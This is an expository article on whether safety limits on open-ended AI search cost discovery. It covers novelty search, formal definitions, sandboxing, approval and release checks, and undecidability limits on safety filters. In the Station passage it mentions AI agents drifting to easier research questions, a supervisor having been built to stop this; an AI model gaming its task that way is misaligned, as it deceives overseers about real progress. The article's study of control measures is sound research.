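# Whether safety constraints defeat the purpose of open-ended search

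## What open-ended search is and where limits can be placed on it

Open-ended search is computation that keeps producing new things without working towards a fixed final goal. The idea developed in artificial life, a field whose researchers simulate worlds of evolving creatures and hope to reproduce the unending inventiveness of biological evolution. Most computer search, by contrast, has a target and some measure of how close it has come, as when a route planner looks for the shortest road or a chess program looks for a winning move. Researchers call anything an open-ended search produces an artifact, which could be a program, a robot's controller, a proof or a new task for another program to solve. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) distinguishes closed problems, where designers fix the task, the vocabulary, the objective and the means of checking answers in advance, from open-ended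 processes, which may have to revise all of these as they run.

Researchers want open-ended search systems because many scientific questions have no score to optimize. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave AI agents the research questions of three published papers but withheld the results. The agents, working in an environment named Station, recovered 62.7% of the withheld findings on average, compared with 15.4% for OpenAI's Codex Multiagent-v2. Wesley (2026) reports in *Autonomous Mathematical Discovery in an Open-World Multi-Agent Environment* that agents in the same environment found results new to the mathematical literature on five problems, including new arrangements of 604 equal spheres that all touch one central sphere in eleven dimensions.

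Because nobody can list in advance what an open-ended search will find, designers can't check its findings for dangers beforehand. They can instead restrict the search by forbidding some artifacts, running the process inside a closed computing environment, or making it wait for a person's approval. Researchers disagree about how much these restrictions hinder the search, and some hold that control and creativity inherently conflict. The effect depends largely on which part of the search is restricted.

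### Deception and stepping stones

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, scores each one, and builds the next generation from slightly altered copies of the high scorers. The score, called fitness, normally measures progress towards the goal. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) argued against this practice because following the measure of progress can lead the search away from the goal, which they call deception. Their example is the woven finger trap, where pulling the fingers apart achieves nothing and escaping starts with pushing them together, which looks like a step backwards. The push is a stepping stone, an intermediate result that leads to a later success but didn't look useful for reaching it. A search that keeps only high scorers tends to discard its stepping stones, and the more ambitious the goal, the harder they are to identify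 in advance.

Their remedy was novelty search, an algorithm that selects candidates for being different from earlier ones and takes no account of the goal. It needs a record of what came before, so the algorithm keeps an archive, a stored collection of past artifacts that were unusual when they appeared. The novelty score of a new candidate is its mean distance to its *k* nearest neighbours:

$$\rho(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{dist}(x,\mu_i)$$

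Here *x* is the behaviour of the new candidate, the μ's are the *k* most similar behaviours in the archive and the current population, and *dist* is whatever measure of difference the designer thinks fits the problem. A candidate whose score passes a set threshold enters the archive.

In a simple example, a robot's behaviour is the point where it stops, the measure is squared distance, and *k* = 3. Earlier robots stopped at (0,0), (1,0), (0,2) and (6,6). A new robot that stops at (1,1) is at squared distances of 2, 1, 2 and 50 from them, so its score is (1 + 2 + 2)/3, or about 1.7. If it stopped at (5,2), the squared distances would be 29, 20, 25 and 17, and its score would be (17 + 20 + 25)/3, or about 20.7. If the goal were at (2,3), a fitness score would rank the first stopping point higher because it is closer to the goal, whereas novelty search ranks the second higher. With a threshold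 of 15, the robot at (5,2) enters the archive. The next robot to stop there scores only (0 + 17 + 20)/3, or about 12.3, and is not added. A behaviour scores lower once it is in the archive, which pushes the search towards new behaviours.

Lehman and Stanley tried this on simulated robots in mazes. A small neural network steered each robot, using six sensors for the distance to the nearest wall and four that worked as a compass towards the goal. One set of runs rewarded robots for finishing near the goal, another rewarded them for finishing where no robot had finished before, and a third handed out scores at random. Everything else was identical. Both mazes had dead ends pointing towards the goal, and the hard one forced a successful search to pass through positions that scored markedly worse than the dead ends did. These are the numbers of runs that produced a robot able to reach the goal:

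| Maze | Novelty search | Reward for nearness to the goal | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | – |

Even on the medium maze, where both methods always succeeded, novelty search needed 18,274 trials on average, while goal-directed search needed 56,334. On the hard maze, rewarding nearness to the goal worked no better than using no specific reward.

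The bottom row is the most relevant to restrictions. With two outer walls removed, robots could wander into empty space, and each could finish somewhere new without learning anything about mazes. Novelty search, which had almost always succeeded in the enclosed maze, almost always failed here. Lehman and Stanley conclude that in some domains novelty search is efficient only if something constrains the space of possible behaviours. So a limit can make the search work, though it matters that these walls closed off worthless ground, since a wall across the only corridor to the goal would have made success impossible.

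They also varied how much detail the search recorded. Recording each robot's final position only by grid square, so that neighbouring spots counted as the same, made little difference except on the coarsest grids; the worst of these, with sixteen squares, took about three times as many trials as the original. Recording only the distance to the goal reduced success to 11 runs of 40, because it merged places at opposite ends of the maze. Capping the archive at 250 entries did no harm. Their explanation is that merging behaviours hurts when it hides stepping stones and otherwise hardly matters. That explanation may well apply to larger systems, but the counts should not be carried over, because a maze is small and has a known exit.

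### What counts as open-ended

In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) define a system as open-ended for a given observer exactly when its output is both novel and learnable. Output is novel if the artifacts keep surprising the observer, and learnable if earlier artifacts help the observer predict later ones. Novelty alone makes a poor definition, because a machine that prints random digits would satisfy it by continually producing new sequences.

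To make this exact, they imagine an observer who watches the artifacts arrive one by one and tries to predict later ones. Write ℓ(*t*,*T*) for the observer's error in predicting artifact number *T* after seeing the first *t*, and E for the average over whatever is random in the system. Novelty is then the condition

$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')]>\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

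In words: freeze the observer's knowledge at any moment, pick any future artifact, and a still later one exists that the observer would predict even less well. Learnability is the condition

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<T,\ \forall t'\ \text{with}\ t<t'<T:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)]<\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

which requires that, for any artifact, having seen more of the history makes it easier to predict. Hughes and colleagues give the homely example of a research student reading another laboratory's papers. The later papers lie ever further from what the student could have guessed at the outset, yet reading each one helps with the next.

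A television showing static fails the test because it stops being novel. The observer soon learns the statistics of the noise, and the only unpredictability left is randomness that better knowledge can't reduce. If somebody keeps switching the set to channels with arbitrary, unrelated kinds of noise, each switch brings novelty, but the sequence isn't learnable because the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

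Whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer. A system that produces a stream of aircraft designs is open-ended for an engineering student, who finds the designs novel and learns from them. It is not open-ended for a mouse, which finds them novel but learns nothing, or for a superintelligent alien that knows all about aircraft, which understands every design but is never surprised. A system whose products outrun human understanding therefore stops being open-ended for humans, however much it keeps producing. So when the observers are people, the definition already requires that they be able to follow what the search is doing, a demand that sounds like a safety restriction.

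Hughes and colleagues also classify systems by how long both conditions hold. A system is infinitely open-ended for an observer if they hold over any span of time, and finitely open-ended if they hold up to some time horizon. Their example of the finite kind is AdA, an agent that Google DeepMind trained in a simulated three-dimensional world with 25 billion possible task variants. Its new abilities kept surprising observers for about a month of training, then began to level off because of limits on the richness of the world and the size of the agent's neural network, neither of which was imposed for safety. Since practical systems reach such limits anyway, it is more useful to ask how much sooner a safety limit would make a search level off than whether the limited search could run forever.

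The definition also doesn't require a search to go everywhere. Hughes and colleagues point out that novelty and learnability don't guarantee coverage. For example, programs that taught themselves superhuman Go were beaten by strategies they had missed, even though these were simple enough for amateurs to learn. Closing a region therefore does not by definition stop a system from being open-ended. Any harm would have to come from losing access to what lay beyond that region.

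*TerraLingua* (2026) observes that most definitions require researchers to choose in advance which dimensions of novelty they will measure, although an open-ended system may produce novelty along dimensions nobody foresaw. This criticism applies to the definition by Hughes and colleagues, because the observer's measure of error determines which features count as interesting and must be fixed before anyone looks at the system.

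Zhu and Van Roy (2026) raise a different objection in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, which is that an agent can keep producing novel and learnable behaviour without getting better at anything. They prefer to measure useful information, meaning the least information about the environment that an agent needs to reach a given level of expected reward. They call an environment open-ended if some agent can keep increasing this quantity in proportion to time.

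Zhu and Van Roy's example environment shows how limits can affect open-ended learning. It has an endless row of switches, each with a hidden value that is more often negative than positive. The agent turns on any finite number of them and receives the sum of their values, plus some noise. If designers permanently confine the agent to the first *M* switches, it has only 2^*M* settings to choose from, so the useful information behind its choices can never exceed *M* log 2, and its learning is not open-ended no matter how long it runs. Without any limit, a standard method called Thompson sampling also fails. It draws a plausible guess at all the hidden values and acts as if the guess were correct. In any such guess infinitely many untried switches look good, so the method cannot settle on a finite choice, and as the number of switches it may use grows, its expected reward falls without bound.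 The method succeeds, and learning stays open-ended, when the agent is limited to a window of switches that widens on a suitable schedule. Zhu and Van Roy prove this only for problems in which actions have no lasting effect on the environment, and they use the window to help learning, not for safety.

### The loop, and where a limit can act

Many open-ended systems run a version of the same loop. The system generates a variant of an artifact in its archive, tests it, and either adds it to the archive or discards it. It then selects parents from the archive for the next round. At some point people take an artifact out and use it.

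Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, ran this loop on programs that rewrite themselves. Each program contains code for doing a task and code for modifying programs, including itself. A chosen parent writes an altered copy of itself. The system tests the copy on tasks such as predicting whether a conference accepted a research paper, or designing the rewards that train a simulated four-legged robot, and then adds it to the archive. The system favours parents that perform well and have few working offspring. When the researchers removed the archive, so that each new program replaced its parent, the median test score dropped from 0.710 to 0.0 on the paper task and from 0.372 to 0.116 on the robot task. The 0.0 needs careful interpretation because it equals the score of the starting program, which failed by answering in the wrong format, and because the 95% interval over five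 runs reached up to 0.560. The difference was still statistically significant on both tasks, and it fits the finding from the mazes that a search loses much of its power when it cannot return to its old intermediate results.

Limits can enter this loop at several points, and they take away different things.

Designers can first limit the search when it generates variants, by allowing only small changes or only changes to certain parts. In *Hyperagents*, a program may edit all of its own code but not the procedures that choose parents and score results. Zhang and colleagues say this restriction helps stability and safety but also holds back self-modification. Limits of this kind prevent the search from reaching some artifacts in a single step, but it may still reach them if a series of permitted changes leads there.

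The next place to set limits is admission. Designers may require a candidate to meet a pass-or-fail standard before it can have offspring (a minimal criterion), admit only new tasks that are neither impossible nor trivial for the current agents, or forbid a whole region of artifacts. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) favours such constraints because they shape exploration without fully specifying a goal, and suggests that the novelty score could account for how close a candidate comes to a safety boundary. A candidate kept out of the archive has no descendants, so rejecting it also excludes everything the search would have built on it, unless the search reaches those artifacts by another route.

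Candidates act during testing, as when a robot moves or a program executes commands. Designers can prohibit harmful actions, or keep them below a set rate, while the system is still learning. Researchers in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) call this safe exploration. Hughes and colleagues describe open-ended search as an aggressive form of exploration and hope that methods from that field will transfer. These limits reduce the information the system gets, because it never observes the result of an action it is not allowed to try.

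Limits can also be placed around the whole process by running it in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to stop it from affecting anything outside. Zhang and colleagues ran their self-modifying programs in one, with no general access to the network and with caps on time, memory and computing power. Station's agents had no web access either, but this was to stop them from looking up the findings they were supposed to rediscover. The candidates inside can still vary freely, but they lose whatever the outside world would have contributed.

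An open-ended search can also require approval before it continues. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recounts that EURISKO, a 1980s program that rewrote its own rules of thumb, owed much of its success to a user who interpreted its output and pruned unproductive lines by hand. The approver need not be human. In Station, an AI Supervisor holds every agent to the research direction it proposed for a minimum period and permits a change only in exceptional cases, such as a missing piece of software. Du and Chung designed the Supervisor and a routine of periodic self-assessment to stop agents from drifting to easier questions. When they removed the two together, the share of findings recovered on one task fell from 75.8% to 57.9%, though this doesn't show how much of the drop was due to the Supervisor.

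The final point where a limit can be placed is the exit, where a release check restricts what leaves the search for use or publication. The earlier restrictions are exploration limits, which restrict what the search may generate, try or keep. A release check removes nothing from the archive, so a dangerous artifact that nobody may publish can still serve as the parent of a harmless and valuable one. But because the check acts only at the exit, it offers no protection against harm caused while candidates are running, or against an artifact that gets out another way.

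## The argument that safety limits must cost discovery

The argument that safety limits inevitably damage an open-ended search has four steps:

1. The most valuable things an open-ended search finds are ones nobody could have foreseen.
2. A safety limit has to separate harmful artifacts from harmless ones, and its designers can do that only for artifacts they can foresee.
3. When an unforeseen artifact appears, a lenient limit may admit something harmful and a strict one may exclude something valuable.
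4. A limit strict enough to stop unforeseen harms will therefore also remove unforeseen discoveries.

The argument depends mostly on the claim about foresight, which is only partly true. A rule that forbids programs to open a network connection covers even programs nobody has imagined yet. Such a rule works when the harm is an act that the designers can name, but not when the harm lies in an artifact's content. For example, a search for scientific findings might turn up a way to make a dangerous pathogen, and somebody would have to understand the finding to know that it is dangerous.

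### How much control designers have

*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) traces the difficulty to how indirectly designers influence an open-ended search. The designers start with an ideal objective, which is what they really want and normally includes causing no harm. They then give the algorithm explicit incentives, which are what it actually rewards. If the search produces agents that can learn, those agents acquire agent incentives, which are what they pursue.

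In ordinary search, the explicit incentives usually express the ideal objective directly, so someone who wants an accurate image classifier rewards accuracy. In open-ended search, they are closer to a guess about which conditions will lead to something good. Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate this with biological evolution, treating it as if its ideal objective had been beneficial general intelligence. Its explicit incentive was only to survive and reproduce, yet human intelligence appeared. Humans pursue things like food and sex, which encouraged reproduction among their ancestors but no longer reliably lead to it. In rich countries, more people die of obesity or drug addiction than of starvation.

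This gap between incentives can also be valuable. Ecoffet and colleagues argue that much of what people value, such as justice and creativity, exists because humans no longer devote themselves entirely to reproduction. Safety researchers usually try to keep an agent's incentives close to the ones its designers chose. In an open-ended search, succeeding might remove some of the best outcomes along with the worst.

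They also compare two societies that want to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and share every finding. In the other, a central agency decides what scientists work on and restricts what they tell each other. The controlled society seems likely to make much less progress, while the free one may spread better methods for making biological or nuclear weapons. But the comparison combines two restrictions that don't have to go together. A society could let scientists choose their subjects and restrict only the publication of dangerous results.

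Ecoffet and colleagues draw mixed evidence from nature. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, so people can sometimes reshape what an open-ended process has made. But an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and cane toads released in Australia did great ecological damage without solving the problem they were meant to solve. They therefore decline to say whether the tension between creativity and control can be resolved. Instead, they propose experiments, such as copying a search partway through and running the copies with different random numbers to see how far they diverge. They also suggest a benchmark for finding desirable artifacts without ever evaluating catastrophic ones.

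Rohin Shah, who summarized the paper in *Alignment Newsletter #115*, expects safety work for open-ended search to look very similar to safety work for agents trained by deep reinforcement learning. He thinks the two involve the same kinds of problems at different levels of difficulty. On that view, open-ended search has no special conflict with safety, though making it safe could still mean giving up a lot of discovery.

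### The claimed triangle of safety, speed and novelty

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim in *Position*, the conference version of *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI*. They argue that an open-ended system faces a three-way trade-off between safety, speed (how fast it generates artifacts) and novelty (how original the artifacts are). They write that improving any two necessarily worsens the third, and they call this trade-off structural.

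They don't derive the triangle or give an equation connecting its three quantities. They support it with the example of OpenClaw, a platform for AI agents that reportedly passed 300,000 users within 60 days of its launch. Its registry of add-on skills grew to more than 5,400, and a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities there. Growth outpaced security in this case, but the example doesn't show that novelty required the vulnerabilities, since developers can often repair a flaw without removing the skill that contains it. In the caption to their diagram, they make the weaker claim that nobody can maximize all three quantities at once. That could be true even if most existing systems could still improve on all three.

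Sheth and colleagues are more formal about safety certificates. Let *h*(*A*) be the harm an artifact *A* would do, and *M*<sub>t</sub> what an observer has learned by time *t*. The estimated risk of a later artifact is the harm the observer expects from it:

$$R_t(A_{t'})=\mathbb{E}[h(A_{t'})\mid M_t]$$

An artifact counts as acceptably safe if this estimate is no higher than some threshold ε. Certification fails over time if

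$$\exists\, t<t'<t^*:\quad R_t(A_{t'})\le\epsilon\quad\text{and}\quad R_t(A_{t^*})>\epsilon$$

For example, suppose the threshold is 0.01, and the observer expects harm of 0.002 from the 50th artifact and 0.03 from the 500th. A certificate based on the 50th doesn't cover the 500th. In the formula as written, the observer makes both estimates at time *t*, and so already rates the later artifact as too risky. The formula doesn't cover the more worrying case, where the later artifact looks safe in advance but turns out not to be.

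The formula also describes a possible failure without proving that open-ended systems must suffer it. Novelty guarantees that some later artifacts will be harder to predict, but not that they will be more harmful. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that a parallel formula, about alignment with human values, doesn't follow from novelty and learnability alone. If nothing a system can produce is harmful, *h* is always zero and certification never fails, however surprising the artifacts become.

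They also answer a sceptic who thinks that open-ended systems are inherently hard to constrain, so safety mechanisms will either fail or restrict the systems enough to undermine their benefits. They reply that they want early analysis of the risks, not broad constraints on development, and that finding problems early can preserve the benefits. This is a reasonable defence of studying the risks, but it leaves open how much any particular constraint would reduce those benefits.

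### Three claims about what limits do

"Tension" can refer to three different claims: that safety limits make open-endedness impossible, that they always prevent at least some discoveries, or that they prevent too many in practice. In its summary of the paper, ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *What If AI Never Stops Learning?* (2026) warns that constraining a system too tightly may limit the creativity that makes it valuable. This is a version of the third claim, and someone can accept it while rejecting the other two.

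The impossibility claim is false under the definition by Hughes and colleagues, which requires only that artifacts keep surprising an observer and that earlier ones help to predict later ones. For example, a system could build towers of blocks by copying the last tower and adding one block, whose colour it picks at random from red, green, blue and black. If the observer's prediction error is measured in bits, each unknown block adds 2 bits, because the four colours are equally likely. An observer who has seen ten towers doesn't know the colours of five blocks in the fifteenth tower, an error of 10 bits, or of ten blocks in the twentieth, an error of 20 bits. Later towers are always harder to predict, and seeing more towers always reduces the error, so the system is open-ended for this observer.

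If black blocks are dangerous and the designers remove them, each unknown block adds about 1.58 bits instead of 2, so the errors fall to 7.9 bits for the fifteenth tower and 15.8 for the twentieth. Both conditions still hold at every height. An observer can be sure that the twentieth tower contains no black block without being able to predict what it will look like. A system can therefore be unpredictable in detail and still keep a fixed property forever.

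The same example shows that a system can meet the definition of open-endedness whether or not a ban removes anything valuable. Twenty blocks can make about 1.1 trillion different towers with four colours and about 3.5 billion with three, so the ban on black blocks removes 99.7% of them. This loss doesn't matter if colour affects only danger. But if the only tower that can stand in a storm needs one black block, the system has lost its best artifact.

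Some limits do end open-endedness, like the permanent restriction to a fixed number of switches in Zhu and Van Roy's example, but not all do. The claim that every limit prevents some discoveries is also too strong, since a safety limit that excluded only worthless areas could help a search, as the outer walls did in Lehman and Stanley's maze. That claim is much more plausible for filters that have to judge programs.

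### What a filter on programs must reject

Many open-ended systems produce programs, and for these, Rice's theorem supports the idea that safety limits reduce discovery. According to *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025), the theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, makes every non-trivial property of program behaviour undecidable. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't, and undecidable if no single procedure can finish and give the right answer for every program. Even whether a program adds one to any number it receives is undecidable.

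Rice's original theorem concerns the results programs return. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove a version for the actions programs perform. This version suits safety better because a program can do damage without ever returning a result.

No safety filter can reach a correct verdict on every program. Given any computation, someone can write a program that silently carries it out and performs a forbidden action if it ends. That program is safe exactly when the computation runs forever, so a perfect filter's verdict would reveal whether the computation ends. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every computation. A filter that always reaches a verdict and never admits an unsafe program must therefore reject some safe ones. It must reject infinitely many, because if there were only finitely many, somebody could list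 them as exceptions and make the filter perfect.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives the example of a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs the forbidden action if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, so nobody can certify it without proving the conjecture.

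He also shows how to construct, for any filter that never admits an unsafe program, a safe program that the filter rejects. The program runs the filter on its own code, performs the forbidden action if the filter admits it, and otherwise does nothing. The filter has to reject this program, because admitting it would make it unsafe. Once rejected, the program does nothing, so it is safe. Its length is about the length of the filter plus a constant. Pérez-Acle built such programs for four simple filters. None of the filters admitted the program built for it, and none of the programs performed the forbidden action in 100,000 steps.

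But a filter can reject a safe program without losing a discovery if it admits another program that behaves the same way. Pérez-Acle's program behaves just like an empty program, which the filter can admit. The same holds more generally if the forbidden action has its own instruction in the programming language. Replacing that instruction with an instruction to stop, wherever it occurs in a safe program, doesn't change the program's behaviour, because a safe program never reaches the forbidden instruction. The new program's text alone shows that it is safe. A filter that admits only programs without the forbidden instruction therefore rejects infinitely many safe programs but still admits one for every safe behaviour.

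Other requirements do force a filter to exclude permitted behaviour. Suppose a filter may admit only programs that eventually output a number for every input. Because the filter always either accepts or rejects a program, one can check every possible program in turn and list the admitted ones as *p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub>, *p*<sub>3</sub> and so on. Another program could take input *n*, run *p*<sub>n</sub> on *n* and add one to the result. It meets the requirement because it always outputs a number, but it differs from each *p*<sub>n</sub> on input *n*. No admitted program behaves the same way, so the filter has excluded a permitted behaviour altogether.

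### Where the result stops applying

The conclusion depends on several conditions, and real systems often break at least one of them.

A designer can monitor actions instead of judging texts. Amer and colleagues prove that if a monitor can observe and stop every action, it can enforce a ban on specified actions without ever interrupting a program that wouldn't have performed one. This doesn't require predicting what the program will do. The method fails if the harm lies in the content that a program delivers, as with the pathogen, because the monitor then has to evaluate the content before delivery, which may again be undecidable.

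Limiting a program's running time also makes its behavior decidable. Anyone can find out whether a program misbehaves within its first million steps by running it for that long in a sandbox. Zhang and colleagues capped the running time of their self-modifying programs, so Rice's theorem doesn't rule out checking what those programs do before the cap. The check may still take a lot of computation. Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that is always right must run for roughly the whole time limit on some programs, so reading the code can't always be quicker than running it.

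*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) points out that Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for all programs but doesn't rule out an answer for a particular one. Designers can therefore require each program to come with a proof of safety that a computer can check. They will exclude safe programs whose proofs nobody has found, but each program they admit will be safe.

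*Tradeoffs in Metaprogramming* derives from Rice's theorem that no procedure can decide, for every program that writes programs, whether all its products will be safe. This holds even if a computer can check each product individually, so designers can't always certify a search once and skip the checks on its products. To guarantee that every product is safe, they have to restrict the generator, for example by having it write in a language in which unsafe programs can't occur.

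Finally, infinitely many rejected programs can amount to a very small loss. Amer and colleagues assume that a generator produces outputs with fixed probabilities. For any tolerance, some finite list of outputs then covers all but that fraction of what the generator will produce. A filter could admit the permitted outputs on this list and block everything else. It would never admit a forbidden output, and the chance of its blocking a permitted one would be below the tolerance. Such a filter exists for any safety policy, although for an undecidable policy no general method can construct it from the list. The assumption of fixed probabilities also fits open-ended search badly. Such a search keeps moving towards outputs that were once improbable, so a list that covered nearly all of its outputs may later miss most of them.

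### Undecidability and open-ended evolution

If filters struggle because program behaviour is undecidable, it matters whether open-ended search needs undecidability. Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil (2016), in *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence*, prove that one strict kind of open-ended search does. They study systems that follow a deterministic, computable rule and can pass through infinitely many states. A state counts as adapted to its environment if a short program can compute a description of the environment from that state. The maximum length allowed for the program determines how demanding the test is.

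Their definition of open-ended evolution requires complexity to keep reaching new heights. Under some measures, a program that merely lists all strings of symbols in order would meet this requirement, so they define strong open-ended evolution, in which complexity also never drops by much. Simple patterns and random noise both score low on the measures they use. One of these, sophistication, is roughly the length of the part of an object's shortest description that captures its structure rather than its random detail.

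The theorem is that if a system keeps returning to adapted states and these show strong open-ended evolution, no algorithm can compute when the adapted states will occur. If an algorithm could, a fixed program plus the number *i* would be enough to describe the *i*-th adapted state. For infinitely many *i*, the number has no pattern, so nearly all the structure in the description would come from the program, which never gets longer. The sophistication of the adapted states would then keep falling back to a low level, which strong open-ended evolution rules out. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues add that no algorithm can compute even an infinite subset of these times.

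This supports the premise that open-ended search produces what nobody can foresee. It also means that no strongly open-ended system could meet an extreme safety requirement, such as an algorithm that lists all of the system's future adaptations in advance. But most safety limits don't require that. The theorem concerns when adaptation happens, not harm, so a designer can still build a system that never performs a forbidden action, just as the block system never uses a black block.

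The result also applies to fewer systems than the paper's title suggests. The proof assumes infinitely many possible states, but real computers have finite memory. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues prove the theorem for three measures of complexity and only conjecture that it holds for similar ones. They also mention an existing algorithm that challenges the conjecture. Their one example of a strongly open-ended system, based on work by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, would have to solve Turing's halting problem, so no computer can run it.

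### How much filters lose on ordinary programs

None of these theorems shows whether safety limits prevent too much discovery in practice. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) argues that the limits following from Rice's theorem are likely to matter in practice. Safety researchers could in principle stick to programs designed to be checkable, but much AI research uses methods such as simulated evolution, which produce arbitrary programs.

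Pérez-Acle's simulations suggest that arbitrary programs are often easy to judge. He ran all 483,641 valid programs of one to four instructions in a small programming language. Methods that gave a verdict only when they had conclusive evidence certified 98.2% of them for safety and were never wrong. He also tested 2.2 million longer random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Watching each program for 8 steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones with 24 instructions, the greatest length tested, but watching for 128 steps missed none at any length. He concludes that the difficulty comes from programs written to defeat the checker and seldom from ordinary ones. But random programs may be a poor guide to an open-ended search, because a search that keeps whatever passes a short test could accumulate programs that misbehave only after the test ends.

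A crude filter can reject many safe models even when safety is decidable. Pérez-Acle also tested a simple rule on small models with a fixed number of states. The rule rejects any model that contains the forbidden action, even if the model can never reach it. It admitted no unsafe models, but it kept 71.9% of the safe models with three states and only 47.3% of those with five. All of these models could be checked exactly, so the whole loss came from the choice of filter.

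## Minimum standards that candidates must meet to reproduce

When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from their hard maze, novelty search almost stopped working, because a robot could always do something new by wandering further into empty space. In *Revising The Evolutionary Computation Abstraction* (2010), they had already proposed solving this problem by letting a robot reproduce only if it stayed inside the maze. This pass-or-fail rule is called a minimal criterion. Some researchers believe open-ended evolution can't last without one. If they are right, the search needs at least one kind of limit, and the important questions are how strict that limit is and which candidates it excludes.

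### How a minimal criterion changes the search

The resulting algorithm, minimal criteria novelty search, tests each candidate, checks whether it meets the criterion, and then gives it a score:

$$s(x)=\begin{cases}\rho(x) & \text{if } x \text{ meets the criterion}\\ 0 & \text{if it does not}\end{cases}$$

Here ρ(*x*) is the ordinary novelty score. Candidates that pass compete on novelty alone. Those that fail drop out, although some other algorithms keep them in a separate population and breed from them.

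In the earlier example, robots had stopped at (0,0), (1,0), (0,2) and (6,6), and a new robot at (5,2) scored 20.7. Suppose the maze is a square running from 0 to 6 in both directions. Another new robot leaves through a gap and stops at (20,20). Its squared distances from the three nearest earlier robots are 392, 724 and 761, so its novelty score is about 626. Plain novelty search rates it about 30 times as high as the robot at (5,2) and breeds from it. Its offspring can score just as well by stopping at (30,30). Under the criterion, the robot at (20,20) scores zero, and the robot at (5,2) becomes a parent instead.

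A minimum standard is a much weaker requirement than high fitness. The maze criterion treats a robot in a far corner the same as one next to the goal, so a stepping stone only has to meet the criterion to reproduce.

Lehman and Stanley took the idea from biology. They describe natural evolution as a process that finds many ways of doing the same thing, since all successful organisms must survive and reproduce. In two maze navigation experiments, their algorithm found solutions more consistently than either plain novelty search or a search that rewarded progress towards the goal.

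A criterion that is too strict can stall the search. If every candidate fails, every score is zero, and the algorithm has no basis for choosing parents until one happens to pass. Designers may then have to breed a first candidate that meets the criterion separately to start the search.

One way around this is to set the standard relative to the current population. *Novelty Search in Competitive Coevolution* (2014) uses a variant that sets the pass mark at a chosen percentile of each generation's fitness scores. If the designers choose the 50th percentile, roughly half the candidates always pass, and they are ranked by novelty alone. But this brings fitness back into the search, so deception can return. In the hard maze, a pass mark based on nearness to the goal could reject the robots most useful to the search.

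A fixed criterion can also reduce the number of novel solutions a search finds, as *Say "Sul Sul!" to SimSim, A Sims-Inspired Platform for Sandbox Game AI* (2020) showed in a simulated world modelled on the game *The Sims*. The aim was to find a wide variety of houses that simple agents could live in. Novelty search collected an average of 181 novel houses without a criterion, but only about 62 with a minimum fitness of either 0.1 or 0.2. However, the average fitness of the population without the criterion was only 0.033, a third of the lower minimum, so many of the extra houses were probably unfit to live in, and the criterion may not have reduced the number of useful houses.

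### Strict, forgiving and absent criteria in Chromaria

In most artificial worlds, nobody deliberately set the minimal criterion for reproducing, such as living long enough to mate, so its strictness is hard to vary. *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution* (Soros and Stanley, 2014) introduced a world called Chromaria in which the experimenter sets the criterion directly.

Chromaria's creatures are shapes made of coloured pixels. A neural network steers each one, using sensors for the colours of the ground under and ahead of it. Each creature gets one attempt to plant itself, and succeeds if its own colours are close enough to those of the ground. It then stays there permanently as part of the ground that later creatures see, and joins a queue of up to 100 parents. A creature that fails, or never tries, disappears without offspring. The world starts white with a colourful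 border, so at first colourful creatures can plant themselves only there.

To measure the match, the program sorts the pixels of the creature and of the ground into eight colours, calculates each colour's share in both, and adds up the differences between the shares. It treats 8 as the maximum total, so a required match of 87.5% means the differences must add up to less than 1.

In *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution*, Soros, Cheney and Stanley (2016) ran this world 50 times from the same first creature. Each run lasted 350,000 reproductions and took five to seven days. A strict criterion required a match of 95% (a difference of less than 0.4), a moderate one 87.5% (less than 1) and a forgiving one 75% (less than 2). Ten further runs had no criterion, so every creature had offspring.

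A creature that is half magenta and half blue fails the strict criterion but passes the moderate one on ground that is 20% magenta, 50% blue and 30% white, because the differences between its colour shares and the ground's add up to 0.6. On ground that is 90% white and 10% blue, they add up to 1.8, and the creature can plant only under the forgiving criterion. The total reaches its maximum of 2 only when the creature and the ground have no colour in common, so the forgiving criterion rejected a creature's colours only in that case. The creature still had to travel before planting, because the program rejected any attempt during its first 25 time steps.

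Soros and colleagues measured how far evolution had spread by sorting the parents into 216 bins every 250 reproductions, based on how much red, green and blue they contained. They counted the bins each run filled at any point, and the separate clusters the filled bins formed at one time. More clusters mean the population has split into more groups of unlike colours.

| Criterion | Runs | Bins filled, of 216 | Average clusters | What happened |
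|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 10 | 51 | 1.34 | The world hardly changed |
| Moderate | 20 | 178.5 | 2.24 | Colours and behaviour kept changing |
| Forgiving | 10 | 216 | 8.59 | Behaviour was most diverse |
| None | 10 | 216 | 12.16 | Planting died out and the world stopped changing |

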